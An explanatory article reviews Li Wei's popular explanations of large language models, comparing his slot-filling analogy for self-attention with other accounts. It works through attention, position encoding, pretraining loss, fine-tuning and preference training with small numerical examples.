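# Li Wei's popular explanations of how large language models work

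## Who is Li Wei, and for whom does he explain language models?

Li Wei is a computational linguist who writes popular explanations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. For most of his career he worked in an older tradition, in which linguists write a language's grammar by hand and a program applies it. Language models have since overtaken that tradition, and in at least one explanation Li Wei describes them in the older tradition's terms.

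Li Wei signs his posts 立委 (*Liwei*), which sounds much like his own name and is also the everyday word for a legislator in Taiwan. Two of his English-language posts from February 2025 are on the developer site of Tencent Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Chinese internet company Tencent. In *Linguists Should Find Self-Attention Intuitively Familiar* (立委, 2025), he calls himself a "lifelong NLP practitioner", referring to natural language processing, the field of getting computers to handle human language. *True Story Behind DeepSeek* (立委, 2025), the edited transcript of a livestream, identifies him as Dr. Wei Li, former vice-president of engineering in the large language model team at Mobvoi, a Chinese AI company.

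In an earlier comment thread, from December 2011, on the Chinese natural language processing blog 52nlp, a user named liwei999 is almost certainly Li Wei, as another reader there mentions "teacher 立委". The thread includes an exchange with a friend in which he seems to be the one who says he works on Chinese "day and night" while keeping up a couple of European languages, which he finds less exciting. He thought his experience would let him build a much more powerful system for Chinese.

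### The terms a newcomer needs

A language model, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it, is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark. Given the probabilities of whole sequences, the probability of the next token follows by division:

$$P(w_m \mid w_1,\dots,w_{m-1}) = \frac{P(w_1,\dots,w_m)}{P(w_1,\dots,w_{m-1})}$$

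As an invented example, suppose a model gives "Anna gave Tom a" a probability of two in a million and "Anna gave Tom a book" a probability of one in ten million. Then "book" has a 5% chance of coming next. A large language model computes such probabilities with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these values.

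Inside the network, every token is a vector, or list of numbers. The University of Rochester's *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) NNs for Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, a set of notes on an earlier kind of network, puts the typical length at about a hundred numbers, and current models use far longer lists. Words that tend to occur near the same words end up with similar vectors, so "dog" is close to "cat". The usual measure of closeness is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If "dog" were (0.9, 0.1), "cat" (0.8, 0.2) and "Tuesday" (0.1, 0.9), the dot product would be 0.74 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.18 for "dog" and "Tuesday".

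A symbolic grammar is a hand-written system of rules and word features, with no such numbers in it. A program called a parser uses the grammar to work out the structure of a sentence. Oregon State University's *Symbolic Natural Language Processing* divides "I prefer a morning flight" into a noun phrase ("I") and a verb phrase, then divides the verb phrase into a verb and its object. "I saw a man with a telescope" has two trees, one for each reading, and the rules alone do not determine which is meant.

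Much of the knowledge in a grammar of Li Wei's kind is stored in the dictionary, under individual words. A subcategorization frame lists the slots that a word provides for others. "Give" has three, for a giver, a gift and a recipient. The frame also records where each of these may stand ("gave Tom a book", "gave a book to Tom") and what sort of thing may fill it. The giver, for example, is normally a person or an institution. A bottom-up parser starts from the words and builds larger units out of them. To read "Anna gave Tom a book", it would first join "a" and "book" into a noun phrase, then look up "give", find the three slots, and test the phrases around the verb against them. *SYNTAGMA* (Christen 2013) describes a working parser along these lines, with a general engine, a separate grammar for each language, and a dictionary with separate features and constraints for each sense of a word.

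A sentence like "The news gave Tom a shock" doesn't fit the frame, because news is not a person and a shock is not something anyone can hand over. The linguist has to loosen the frame or write a second one, and then check that the change has not broken the analysis of other sentences. A grammar for real text needs many such repairs.

### From grammars to language models

By his account, Li Wei and his peers built parsers of this sort "for decades", but he noticed the neural alternative early. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Its "playground" was a web page where a user could type text and watch the model continue it. In the livestream, he recalls being immersed in the playground when it appeared and "sensing an approaching storm". Around that time he also made two slides comparing the architectures of the "grammar school" and the neural network school, and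 he was still pointing readers to them in 2025.

Li Wei took longer to understand how the new systems worked. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind them. Li Wei recounts a conversation in which a colleague, Lü Zhengdong, traced the idea from translation networks at Google Brain through work at the Montreal institute Mila to the transformer and then OpenAI's models. Li Wei replied that pioneers could see such a path clearly, but that for "us symbolic refugees" reading the paper "felt like drinking from a firehose". He says this was because he and his peers met the finished design without the steps that had led to it. Then "one day, it clicked", when he came to see self-attention as another way of filling the slots of a subcategorization frame.

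Li Wei, a convert from symbolic methods, now calls them "obsolete" and grants them a single merit, transparency. When a hand-written grammar parses a sentence incorrectly, its author can trace the error to a particular rule and change it. Errors in a neural network can't be traced and fixed as directly.

He gives two reasons for the verdict. The first is that language models can describe words more finely. His grammars had a few hundred "one-hot" features, switches that are either on or off (noun or not, animate or not), while a language model uses vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The count matters less than he implies, since three hundred switches already allow more combinations than any dictionary could use. His stronger point is that the numbers are graded, so a word can be somewhat like an animal or nearly a tool, and that training finds them without a linguist deciding each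 one. His second reason is that transformers handle text, audio and video, while even the most ambitious symbolic grammar is meant to cover only human languages. This is true, but it is unlikely to persuade a linguist who only wants to analyse sentences.

Historians of the field usually put a third reason first, the expert labor that symbolic systems required. Zhan Weidong, a computational linguist at Peking University, gives this reason in *Rethinking the Integration of Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence Through Paradigm Shifts* (2026). Like Li Wei, Zhan credits symbolic systems with clear chains of reasoning, but finds that they depended on experts to enter every piece of knowledge and so never covered the variety of real language. Zhan considers it a deeper problem that linguists have produced many sound analyses of particular constructions, but no one has found a way to assemble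 them into a model of a whole language.

### What Zhan would keep

Li Wei and Zhan agree that hand-built grammars failed, but they disagree about what linguists should do next. Li Wei's essay helps its readers understand language models but suggests little work for linguists. Zhan thinks linguists' knowledge is still worth having, provided that they deliver it as data instead of rules. By data he means carefully built sets of ordinary sentences and questions that expose gaps in a model's understanding.

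Zhan argues that machines are better than people at observing how words are distributed across huge amounts of text, but that people are still better at regularities that the distribution does not fully show. One of his examples is a Chinese sentence in which an accountant turns round and opens the safe "behind him". Replacing "behind" with "in front of" doesn't change the scene, because "behind" gives the safe's position before the turn and "in front of" gives its position after it. Native speakers understand this without noticing, but a linguist can explain why it happens, find other cases and turn them into test questions. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to, is a well-known precedent. It grew out of a single pair of sentences that the computer scientist Terry Winograd devised in 1971. The English version has 273 questions and a later Chinese one has 1,838.

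Zhan's own group is building such a test for Chinese constructions and tried it on eight leading models in October 2025. One question concerns a sentence meaning "Teacher Zhang came back from a trip and brought the three of us six books". The only correct answer is that Zhang brought six books for three people. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, also accepted the statement that each person got two books. Most people would probably guess this, but the sentence does not say it. Zhan attributes the mistake to training that stresses reasoning, but this explanation does not fit GPT-4o well, because its training lacked that emphasis. The result also comes from a single question, and newer models have since replaced all four.

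Another of Zhan's results fits Li Wei's verdict better. In a 2024 competition on how well systems understand descriptions of space in Chinese, one task was to label the role each phrase plays in such a description, which is much like filling the slots of a frame. The six best teams all scored above 91, and the top score was 94.29. Zhan concludes that questions based on linguists' own categories no longer test models much. One could equally conclude that the work people used to build symbolic parsers for is largely done.

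So "obsolete" describes the parsers well, but it is less accurate if applied to what linguists know. Zhan's article does not settle the question either. It explains how linguists' data could reveal models' weaknesses and provide targets for training, but it reports no experiment in which a model improved after training on such data. Zhan's closing point may be stronger, that neural networks remain hard to interpret and that explaining how they handle language is a task for linguistics. Transparency is also the one thing Li Wei finds missing in them.

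### How he addresses his readers

Li Wei did not always try to make things easy for his readers. In the 2011 thread on 52nlp, the friend passed on complaints from readers, one of whom found Li Wei's posts impossible to learn from, and quoted his remark that young people who want to learn should suffer a little. The friend said he was willing to suffer, but that someone who had never built a real system would not know where to start. He advised Li Wei to take one idea at a time, say where it came from and who opposed it, and give examples, as their acquaintance Wu Jun had done in a popular series on the mathematics of language processing. Li Wei, who evidently wrote the reply, blamed lack of time and said young people would benefit from the posts once they had started building something themselves.

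The essay on self-attention comes much closer to what the friend wanted. It has one idea, illustrated with the everyday verb "eat", and some history. Li Wei addresses it in the first line to "my linguistics and symbolic NLP peers", then tells them that their confusion comes from jargon and engineering detail and that they share the underlying principles. He admits that he couldn't understand the famous paper at first, which makes it easier for other specialists to admit the same. He also quotes two colleagues. Lü gives the insiders' view, and Bai Shuo, quoted near the end, describes attention as the common "currency" that language processing had always needed, an idea that readers from the grammar side can take some pride in. The essay has no formulas, and Li Wei mentions dot products and weighted sums without working through an example. He also leaves "one-hot" undefined, which is reasonable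 for the peers he names but difficult for other readers.

For an industry audience, Li Wei drops almost all the linguistics. The livestream was for InfoQ, a news site for software developers, and its questions are practical, such as which part of DeepSeek's work a programmer should try to reproduce. He answers with rules of thumb and doesn't mention verb frames or parsers. He says a strong general model gets 60 to 70% accuracy on a specialised task without further work, and a product needs at least 80 to 85% before it is worth launching. He is also freer with predictions, and gives his own definition of artificial general intelligence, the point at which AI can replace half of human work.

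A search found no explainer by Li Wei in Chinese for general readers. Chinese linguists have another guide in Chinese, by Yuan Yulin of the University of Macau and Peking University. In *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models*, Yuan (2024) begins with how ChatGPT handles ambiguous pronouns, then explains attention, word vectors and the feedforward networks that work alongside attention, and ends by asking what these models mean for theories of syntax and meaning. Yuan proceeds more gradually than Li Wei and includes the mathematical principles. Li Wei's essay skips most of those stages and starts from the verb and its slots, on the assumption that a linguist who knows how "eat" selects its subject and object already understands most of what is needed.

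## How does he explain the transformer?

In a symbolic grammar, the entry for "eat" has two slots, one for a noun before the verb that names the eater, normally an animal or a person, and one for a noun after it that names something edible. Li Wei bases most of his account of the transformer on this entry, matching its parts to the three vectors that self-attention computes for every token. The query corresponds to the slots, which specify what words to look for. The key corresponds to the features that identify a word as a match, such as being a noun, being animate, or naming an action or a time. The value is the content that goes into the slot. He complains that no one had told him the three terms were "just dynamic slot-filling".

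He also calls the value a "carrot" and says that a head word "digs" its slots, which is puzzling in English. Both words probably come from the Chinese saying *yī gè luóbo yī gè kēng*, "one radish, one pit", which means that everyone has a place and no place holds two. (The Chinese word for "carrot" contains the word for "radish".) A search found no Chinese version of the post to confirm this. The saying suits grammars better than attention, because in a grammar one phrase fills one slot, while in self-attention every available token contributes to the result, though most contribute very little.

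### The slots as arithmetic

The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer puts the whole operation in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. Multiplying Q by the transposed K takes the dot product of every query with every key, which gives a grid of scores. d is the number of entries in each query or key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights for each token are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying by V mixes the values in those proportions.

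An invented example, the phrase "the apple the cat ate", can illustrate Li Wei's verb. The example ignores both instances of "the" and gives each query and key only two numbers, the first for "animate" and the second for "edible". The key for "apple" is (0, 2), the key for "cat" is (2, 0), and the key for "ate" is (0, 0). The query for "ate" is (0, 2), which stands for the slot of the thing eaten. Its dot product is 4 with the key for "apple" and 0 with each of the other two keys. Dividing by √2 turns the 4 into 2.83, and *e* to that power is about 16.9, compared with 1 for each of the others. "Apple" therefore gets 16.9 out of 18.9, or 89% of the weight.

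| Token | Key | Weight with query (0, 2), the thing eaten | Weight with query (2, 0), the eater |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 2) | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| cat | (2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| ate | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column needs a second query. A single query of (2, 2), for both slots at once, would give the cat and the apple 0.49 each, without showing which ate the other. Transformers avoid this problem by using several attention "heads", which are separate sets of queries, keys and values that run side by side. Chen Jianfei (陈键飞) explains in *Transformer*, a set of lecture slides for a course at Tsinghua University, that one set of queries and keys can capture only one pattern of connection. Li Wei mentions that attention is multi-headed, but he equates the query with the whole subcategorization frame, when it is closer to a single slot.

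### Which word does the looking?

In the phrase above, both nouns come before the verb. The more usual order, "the cat ate the apple", causes trouble for Li Wei's account, because in a GPT-type model each token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. Chen's version of the formula includes the device that enforces this, a grid M called a mask:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

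M is zero where the key comes from the same token as the query or an earlier one, and minus infinity everywhere else, so softmax gives every later token a weight of zero. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a visual lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, explains that the model predicts the next token at every position at once during training, and a later token would give away the answer.

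At "ate", the query for something edible can therefore be compared only with "cat" and "ate". Both score zero, so each gets a weight of 0.5. A parser in the same position leaves the object slot open until the next noun. Softmax can't do this because the weights must add up to 1, so the result is an even mix of two irrelevant values. Training has to make such mixes harmless, for instance by keeping the values involved close to zero.

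The model can link the verb to its object only when it reaches "apple", whose query matches the key of "ate". Li Wei's account allows for this, since he says every token carries all three vectors because every word can be both a seeker and a target. But in his example "eat" supplies the query and "apple" the key. That would be correct for the encoder, the first half of the original transformer, which processed a complete sentence before the other half translated it. In his postscript, however, he advises readers to set the translation machinery aside and says the GPT design, which has no encoder, "reveals the essence".

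Chen's slides interpret queries and keys in a similar way, but with the direction right. Their example is a Chinese sentence meaning "Xiao Ming eats an apple and he finds it tasty". Each word's key represents its part of speech, and its query represents the parts of speech it can combine with. The query at "apple" is for a verb (what happened to the apple?) and a subject (who did it?). This reverses Li Wei's frame, giving the noun slots for the verb and its subject. Linguists usually put the slots in the verb's entry, but categorial grammar, a formal theory in which words combine like functions and their arguments, has an operation called type-raising that turns a noun phrase into something that takes a verb.

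Yuan also uses an example in which a later word takes information from an earlier one. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the query of "his" might stand for "a noun describing a male", and the key of "John" for "I am such a noun". Because the two match, the network passes information from "John" to "his". Yuan compares this to a matchmaking service with three checklists for each word. He is less exact about the third, the value, which he describes as the word's vector after attention has weighted it. Attention applies its weights to the value, so the value must exist before the weighting.

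Even a careful explanation can get the direction of attention wrong. In "a fluffy blue creature", Sanderson and Sun give "creature" the query and "fluffy" the key, but then write that "fluffy" attends to "creature". By the usual convention, the token with the query attends to the token with the key, so "creature" attends to "fluffy".

### Word order, and features without names

Animacy and edibility don't settle every case. In "the man the dog bit", the man and the dog are both animate, so a query of (2, 0) for the biter gives each 0.49. English speakers use word order here, and Li Wei's frame includes it by putting the subject before the verb and the object after it. But his list of key features omits position, and the bare attention formula gives each token the same result whatever order the tokens come in. Chen and Yuan both illustrate this with the Chinese for "man bites dog" and "dog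 bites man". The mask gives a model some information about order, but designers normally add position explicitly.

One method is to add a vector *p* for the position to the vector *x* for the word before computing queries and keys. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the grids of weights that turn a token's vector into its query and its key, the score between tokens *i* and *j* then splits into four parts:

$$(x_i+p_i)^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K(x_j+p_j)=x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kx_j+x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kp_j+p_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kx_j+p_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kp_j$$

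The first part depends only on the two words, the last depends only on their positions, and the middle two each combine a word with a position. Suppose the last part adds 2 to the score of the token just before the verb. "Dog" now scores 6 and "man" 4, and scaling and softmax give them weights of 0.80 and 0.19. Chen then describes a newer method, rotary position embedding, in which the network rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that order affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

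Some heads might not need the lexical features at all. Chen's slides include one whose queries and keys contain only position. It links "eat" and "apple" because they are next to each other, whereas Li Wei explains the same link by edibility.

The larger difference from a grammar is that training, not a linguist, determines the features. They come from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which start as random numbers and change in whatever way improves the model's predictions. Sanderson and Sun explain that each head in GPT-3 reduces a token's 12,288 numbers to a query and a key of 128 numbers each. None of the 128 has a name, and it may be that none of them, and no simple combination of them, stands for "edible". Sanderson and Sun say that their own example, a head that connects nouns to adjectives, is made up, and they warn that it is much harder to work out what real heads do. Li Wei's essay does not include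 this warning.

### Group marriage

Li Wei explains the weighted sum with an analogy to family life rather than grammar. In it, tokens "flirt" with one another through their dot products and live in group marriage. Their children, the tokens of the next layer, inherit traits from several parents, and the stronger relationships count for more. This analogy is better than the carrot in its pit because it allows for many contributors of unequal weight, and readers are likely to remember it.

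Unlike marriage, however, attention isn't mutual. The weight that "apple" gives to "ate" comes from the query of "apple" and the key of "ate". The weight that "ate" gives to "apple" comes from two different vectors, and in a GPT-type model it is zero whenever "apple" comes later.

The metaphor of children is misleading too, because a child is a new person, while a transformer keeps one vector for each position from the first layer to the last, and each layer adds to it. If $E$ is the vector for "creature", the attention step computes a change $\Delta E$ from "fluffy" and "blue", and the next layer receives $E+\Delta E$. In Sanderson and Sun's example, the vector for "tower" starts by representing tall buildings in general. Putting "Eiffel" before it moves the same vector towards Paris and iron, and putting "miniature" before that moves it away from large things. Li Wei's term for what a token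 passes on, its "semantic essence", is misleading in a similar way. The value is only the adjustment that a particular head has learned to make, so the same word passes on different things through different heads.

Chen uses a less colourful image, in which everyone in a room has a table number and a piece of information, and people at the same table pool what they know. If six people are at tables 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the first and third people each leave with half of what the other brought, the three at table 2 each leave with a third from each member of their table, and the last person leaves with only their own. This image lacks the gradations of Li Wei's flirting. It also lacks the direction, because in this example each person's query is the same as their key. But it does explain the word "dynamic", which Li Wei uses repeatedly and never defines. Training fixes what each table is for,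 while the words in the input determine who sits there.

The alternative is to learn a fixed weight between each pair of positions, regardless of the words in them. Chen estimates that one such design, for texts of 8,000 tokens with vectors of 2,048 numbers and 100 layers, would need about 13 trillion weights, while a transformer needs 1.67 billion. The fixed design would also mix the third and seventh words of every text in the same way.

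### The database and the currency

The words "query", "key" and "value" come from databases, and the database in attention is the text itself, with an entry for each token so far. Li Wei says that the words' origin misled him and his colleagues. They took a database lookup to mean a dictionary lookup, and thought that embeddings, the vectors a model starts from, already did that. They were right about embeddings, since the starting vector for "mole" is the same whether the text is about an animal, a spy or chemistry.

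Chen develops the comparison as a small program. As the program reads the sentence about Xiao Ming, it stores his name under "subject" and "apple" under both "object" and "food". When it reaches "he", it loads the subject. Chen then gives a second sentence, "Xiao Ming told Xiao Hua that he came first", where "he" could be either person, so loading the subject is only a guess. Chen lists two requirements that an ordinary database doesn't meet. The lookup must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the weights produces a small change in the result, so that training can improve it. It must also be fuzzy. In Chen's fruit database, a query for an orange returns a blend of 80% orange, 10% lemon and small amounts of five other entries. The analogy is therefore sound if the text replaces the dictionary and a graded match replaces the exact one, and Li Wei didn't need to treat it as misleading.

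Li Wei complains that the field's jargon hides a familiar idea. *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models" (2023)*, a notebook of reading notes, objects instead that the names overstate what the code does. It calls them proof that students of AI should relearn Drew McDermott's critique of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. The same caution applies when Li Wei calls a query "the slot for an eater", because that name describes what a linguist hopes the code does.

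His last comparison, Bai Shuo's common "currency", is meant to cover syntax, semantics, pragmatics and world knowledge. The example of the man and the dog shows what is right about the comparison. Animacy and position are different kinds of evidence, but both become amounts in one score, so more of one can make up for a lack of the other. In a symbolic grammar, the linguist has to write a rule for which takes priority.

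World knowledge fits the comparison less well, because much of it reaches the model's vectors through the feedforward networks, which process each token separately after each attention step. According to Yuan, attention retrieves information from earlier in the text, while the feedforward networks supply what the model learned in training, such as that "Trump" often follows "Donald". Yuan attributes 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion weights to the feedforward networks, and Sanderson and Sun count just under 58 billion for attention. Li Wei names both parts as the core of the transformer, but describes the feedforward networks only as "nonlinear transformations". The closest thing to a common currency in the network is probably the vector at each position, since attention and the feedforward networks both read from it and add to it.

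### Are the layers a parser?

Li Wei's boldest claim is that transformer layers "do the same" as the bottom-up parsers he used to build, but with vectors instead of symbols. Yuan's account of successive layers makes this plausible. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the first layer might establish that "wants" and "cash" are verbs, and the second might establish that the bank is a financial institution and that "his" refers to John. Yuan offers this as an illustration and adds that researchers don't fully understand how models track such information.

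The layers differ from a parser in other respects. A bottom-up parser that has joined "a" and "book" treats the noun phrase as a single new unit, and it ends with a tree for the whole sentence. A transformer never creates a unit for the phrase. It keeps the same number of vectors throughout, so anything it computes about "a book" has to go into the vector of an existing token.

A GPT-type model also can't go back and revise the vectors of earlier tokens. In "I saw a man with a telescope", it has finished processing "saw" and "man" before it reaches "telescope". Programs that run these models store the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, because nothing later will change them. Only the vectors from "telescope" onwards can therefore reflect whether the man had the telescope or I saw him through it. Sanderson and Sun give the extreme example of a detective novel that breaks off at "Therefore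 the murderer was". The model predicts the name from the vector for "was", which must by then contain everything relevant from the whole book.

Yuan summarises a study by Wang and colleagues (2022) that traced what individual heads do when the small version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers did this partly by working backwards through the model's calculations. In Yuan's summary, nine heads contribute. Two mark the second "John" as a repeat of the first, four use that mark to suppress "John", and three copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

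This supports part of Li Wei's account, since heads do specialise and carry information from one word to another that uses it. But the frame of "give" would not have solved the problem, because it requires the recipient to be a person, and John and Mary are both people. The heads find the answer by eliminating the name that occurs twice, and none of the nine, as Yuan describes them, connects "gave" to its slots. The study covers one sentence pattern in a small model from 2019, so it leaves open whether other heads work like a subcategorization frame.

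GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, a total of 9,216, and training attaches no grammatical label to any of them. Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues wanted a neural parser whose decisions people could interpret, and found the number of attention patterns an obstacle. In *Rethinking Self-Attention*, they designed a new kind of attention layer for the parser, in which each head represents a label from the start.

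## How does he explain training and the abilities it produces?

In his essay on self-attention, Li Wei says almost nothing about how a transformer gets its weights, but he claims that "next-token prediction (NTP) is the key to general intelligence". He adds that in the "decoder" of a GPT-type model, analysis and understanding happen in the same stream as text generation. Three other posts he published on Tencent Cloud in the same few weeks of early 2025 cover the stages of training.

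### Predicting the next token

Next-token prediction resembles a word-chain game, in which each player adds to what the last one said. The game gives the task its nickname in National Taiwan University's *大型語言模型的學習歷程* ("The Learning Process of Large Language Models"), a set of lecture slides. One example begins "Taiwan's highest mountain is". The correct next character is 玉 ("jade"), which starts the name Yushan, and the model gives it a probability of 0.73, against 0.18 for "big" and 0.09 for "person". The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, depends only on *p*, the probability the model gave to the token that really came next:

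$$\text{loss}=-\ln p$$

The loss is 1.39 at a probability of 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.31 at 0.73. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

A model that had learned only which characters are common would predict poorly here. Its weights have to reflect a fact about Taiwan to make 玉 likely after this phrase but not after "Japan's highest mountain is". Other predictions depend on grammar. After "the keys to the cabinet", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The verb Li Wei uses, "ate", also helps with prediction, since a model that assigns higher probability to something edible after "the cat ate the" will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

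But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easier than these. Suppose that phrases like "the keys to the cabinet" come up once in a thousand tokens, and that a model raises the probability it gives the correct verb from 0.5 to nearly 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.0007. Matching the verb to the nearest noun works most of the time, so a model can get most verbs right without learning the real rule. Good prediction can therefore require grammar and facts, but a fairly low loss doesn't prove that a model has learned any particular rule or fact.

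According to *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025), very few researchers believed the method would work when Ilya Sutskever and his colleagues at OpenAI proposed it as a training strategy in 2018.

Li Wei's remark about the decoder accurately describes the machinery. A GPT-type model passes the user's question through the same layers that later produce the answer, and it computes an unused prediction after each word of the question. Whether this is understanding depends on a definition he doesn't give. The 2025 paper on statistical foundations describes the training of such models as learning statistical patterns, without "explicit linguistic rules or semantic grounding".

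His claim also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model predicts tokens across a very large body of text. A second set of slides, National Taiwan University's *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment) 範式的強大與極限* ("The Power and Limits of the Pretrain–Alignment Paradigm"), shows how Meta's Llama 2 responds after pretraining alone. Asked "What is Machine Learning?", it gives a correct definition and then repeats it. The lecturer concludes that such a model is unusable.

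### Compression, and a cat

Li Wei explains pretraining more fully in *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?* (立委, 2025). He writes that language models "are not databases" and that training compresses the knowledge behind the data, including common sense, instead of storing the details.

Compression has an exact meaning here that he doesn't mention. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text, and a token with probability *p* then takes about −log₂ *p* bits, which is two bits at 0.25 and one bit at 0.5. This is the loss in different units, so a model that predicts better also makes smaller files. Li Wei uses the word more loosely, to mean that the weights are a kind of digest of the text. The sizes of models and their training data support this description. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights, which fill about 16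 gigabytes. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is too much for the weights to store word for word.

He is less accurate when he says that models "don't aim to memorize" rare details. The loss is computed the same way for patterns and details, so the digits of a phone number count as much as any other tokens. Models lose most rare details because they have limited capacity and each detail appears only a few times in training. They can often reproduce text that appears many times, such as a famous poem. When a model lacks a detail, it still has to give some token a high probability, which is one source of hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. Li Wei doesn't draw that conclusion in the post, though it follows from his account.

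Li uses the sentence "cat chases mouse" to explain why models still benefit from more text after hundreds of billions of tokens, even though one would expect most of it to be repetition. The sentence is simple, but it involves how the species are related, how predators behave, movement through space, and who does what to whom. The many dimensions of knowledge combine into a huge number of possible sentences, and each new one helps the model learn the pattern more precisely.

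This is a good explanation, and some invented numbers make it clearer. With 500 animals and 100 verbs, there are 25 million sentences of the form "cat chases mouse", and no collection of text contains more than a small fraction of them. If the model sorts the animals into ten groups and the verbs into another ten, it has only a thousand combinations to learn. More text helps it draw the groups correctly.

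Li Wei treats continued improvement as a puzzle because he expects diminishing returns, but models can keep improving while returns diminish. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that ten times as much data lowers the loss by about 20%, as long as the model is large enough to use it. Lowering it by another 20% takes ten times as much data again.

### From school to the prompt

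Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It starts from the weights that pretraining produced and normally uses the same loss. In one example from National Taiwan University, the input is "USER: Who are you? AI:" and the correct next token is "I". The lecturer compares pretraining to the years before school and fine-tuning to school, where people supply the right answers. In this comparison, the stage after fine-tuning is working life, where people only say how well someone did.

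Li Wei offers no similar picture of fine-tuning. In the InfoQ livestream, he treats it as a practical tool that a company uses, with data from its own field, to make a general model good enough to sell. He also says programmer friends found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, worked better than fine-tuning but needed far more computing power, though he gives no figures from their tests. He says reinforcement learning did better because people can write only so many examples, while a model can generate its own without limit. That makes sense for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but is less convincing for a letter to a customer, which has no answer to check.

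A prompt can achieve some of what fine-tuning does without changing the weights. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a model will probably continue with "short", because attention carries information from the earlier pairs to the last position. This is called in-context learning. A search found no post in which Li Wei explains it, though there may be one on his own blogs. He comes closest in *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (立委, 2025), where he says that an agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in several steps, changes the interaction but not the model.

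### Learning from preferences

Li Wei gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) about one sentence, in the livestream. He says OpenAI used it early on to match its models to human preferences, but Meta and many others struggled with the usual method and moved to a simpler one called DPO. He doesn't explain either method or offer an analogy.

In RLHF, people compare answers instead of writing them. National Taiwan University illustrates this with two replies to a question about Taiwan's highest mountain, "Yushan" and "Does anyone know?" The second is a reasonable continuation of a post on a web forum, so a pretrained model may well produce it, but anyone choosing between the two will prefer the first. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. If $r_1$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_2$ the score of the rejected one, its loss is

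$$-\ln\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person would choose the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, as in next-token prediction. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, had three steps, which ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译][论文] DeepSeek-R1*, outlines in notes to a Chinese translation of a DeepSeek paper. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model, then had people rank sampled answers to train the reward model, and finally used an algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring answers more likely. DPO, or direct preference optimization, does without the separate reward model. It puts the following quantity in place of the score:

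$$r=\beta\,\ln\frac{p(\text{answer})}{p_0(\text{answer})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model now gives to the whole answer, $p_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant. Lowering the loss therefore makes the preferred answer more likely than it was before this stage and the rejected answer less likely.

Li Wei is right about Meta, which used PPO for Llama 2 in 2023 and DPO for Llama 3 a year later. But DPO still learns from human choices, so Meta changed the algorithm more than the aim. Raschka, who writes about machine learning for programmers, says that almost all models went through RLHF. Li Wei also leaves out RLHF's main weakness, which is that people may prefer an answer that isn't correct, as Aalto University's *Summary* of a course on language models notes.

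### The kite

Li Wei is much more interested in the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. He most admires R1-Zero, an experimental version. Zhang Huimin (张慧敏, 2025) explains in *DeepSeek-R1是怎样炼成的？* ("How Was DeepSeek-R1 Made?") that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without fine-tuning or human feedback, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimization.

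The algorithm has the model answer the same question several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose that one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage *A* of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. In its simplest form, the loss for each token of an answer is $-A\ln p$, which is the pretraining loss multiplied by *A*. Minimizing it makes every token of the correct answer more likely, including its chain of thought.

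Li Wei compares the worry that a model's reasoning will wander when only the final answer guides it to the fear that a kite on a single string will nosedive. When his interviewer asked whether a model might start writing poetry in the middle of a program, he put the chance at practically zero, because the model had already learned from huge amounts of text to express itself coherently.

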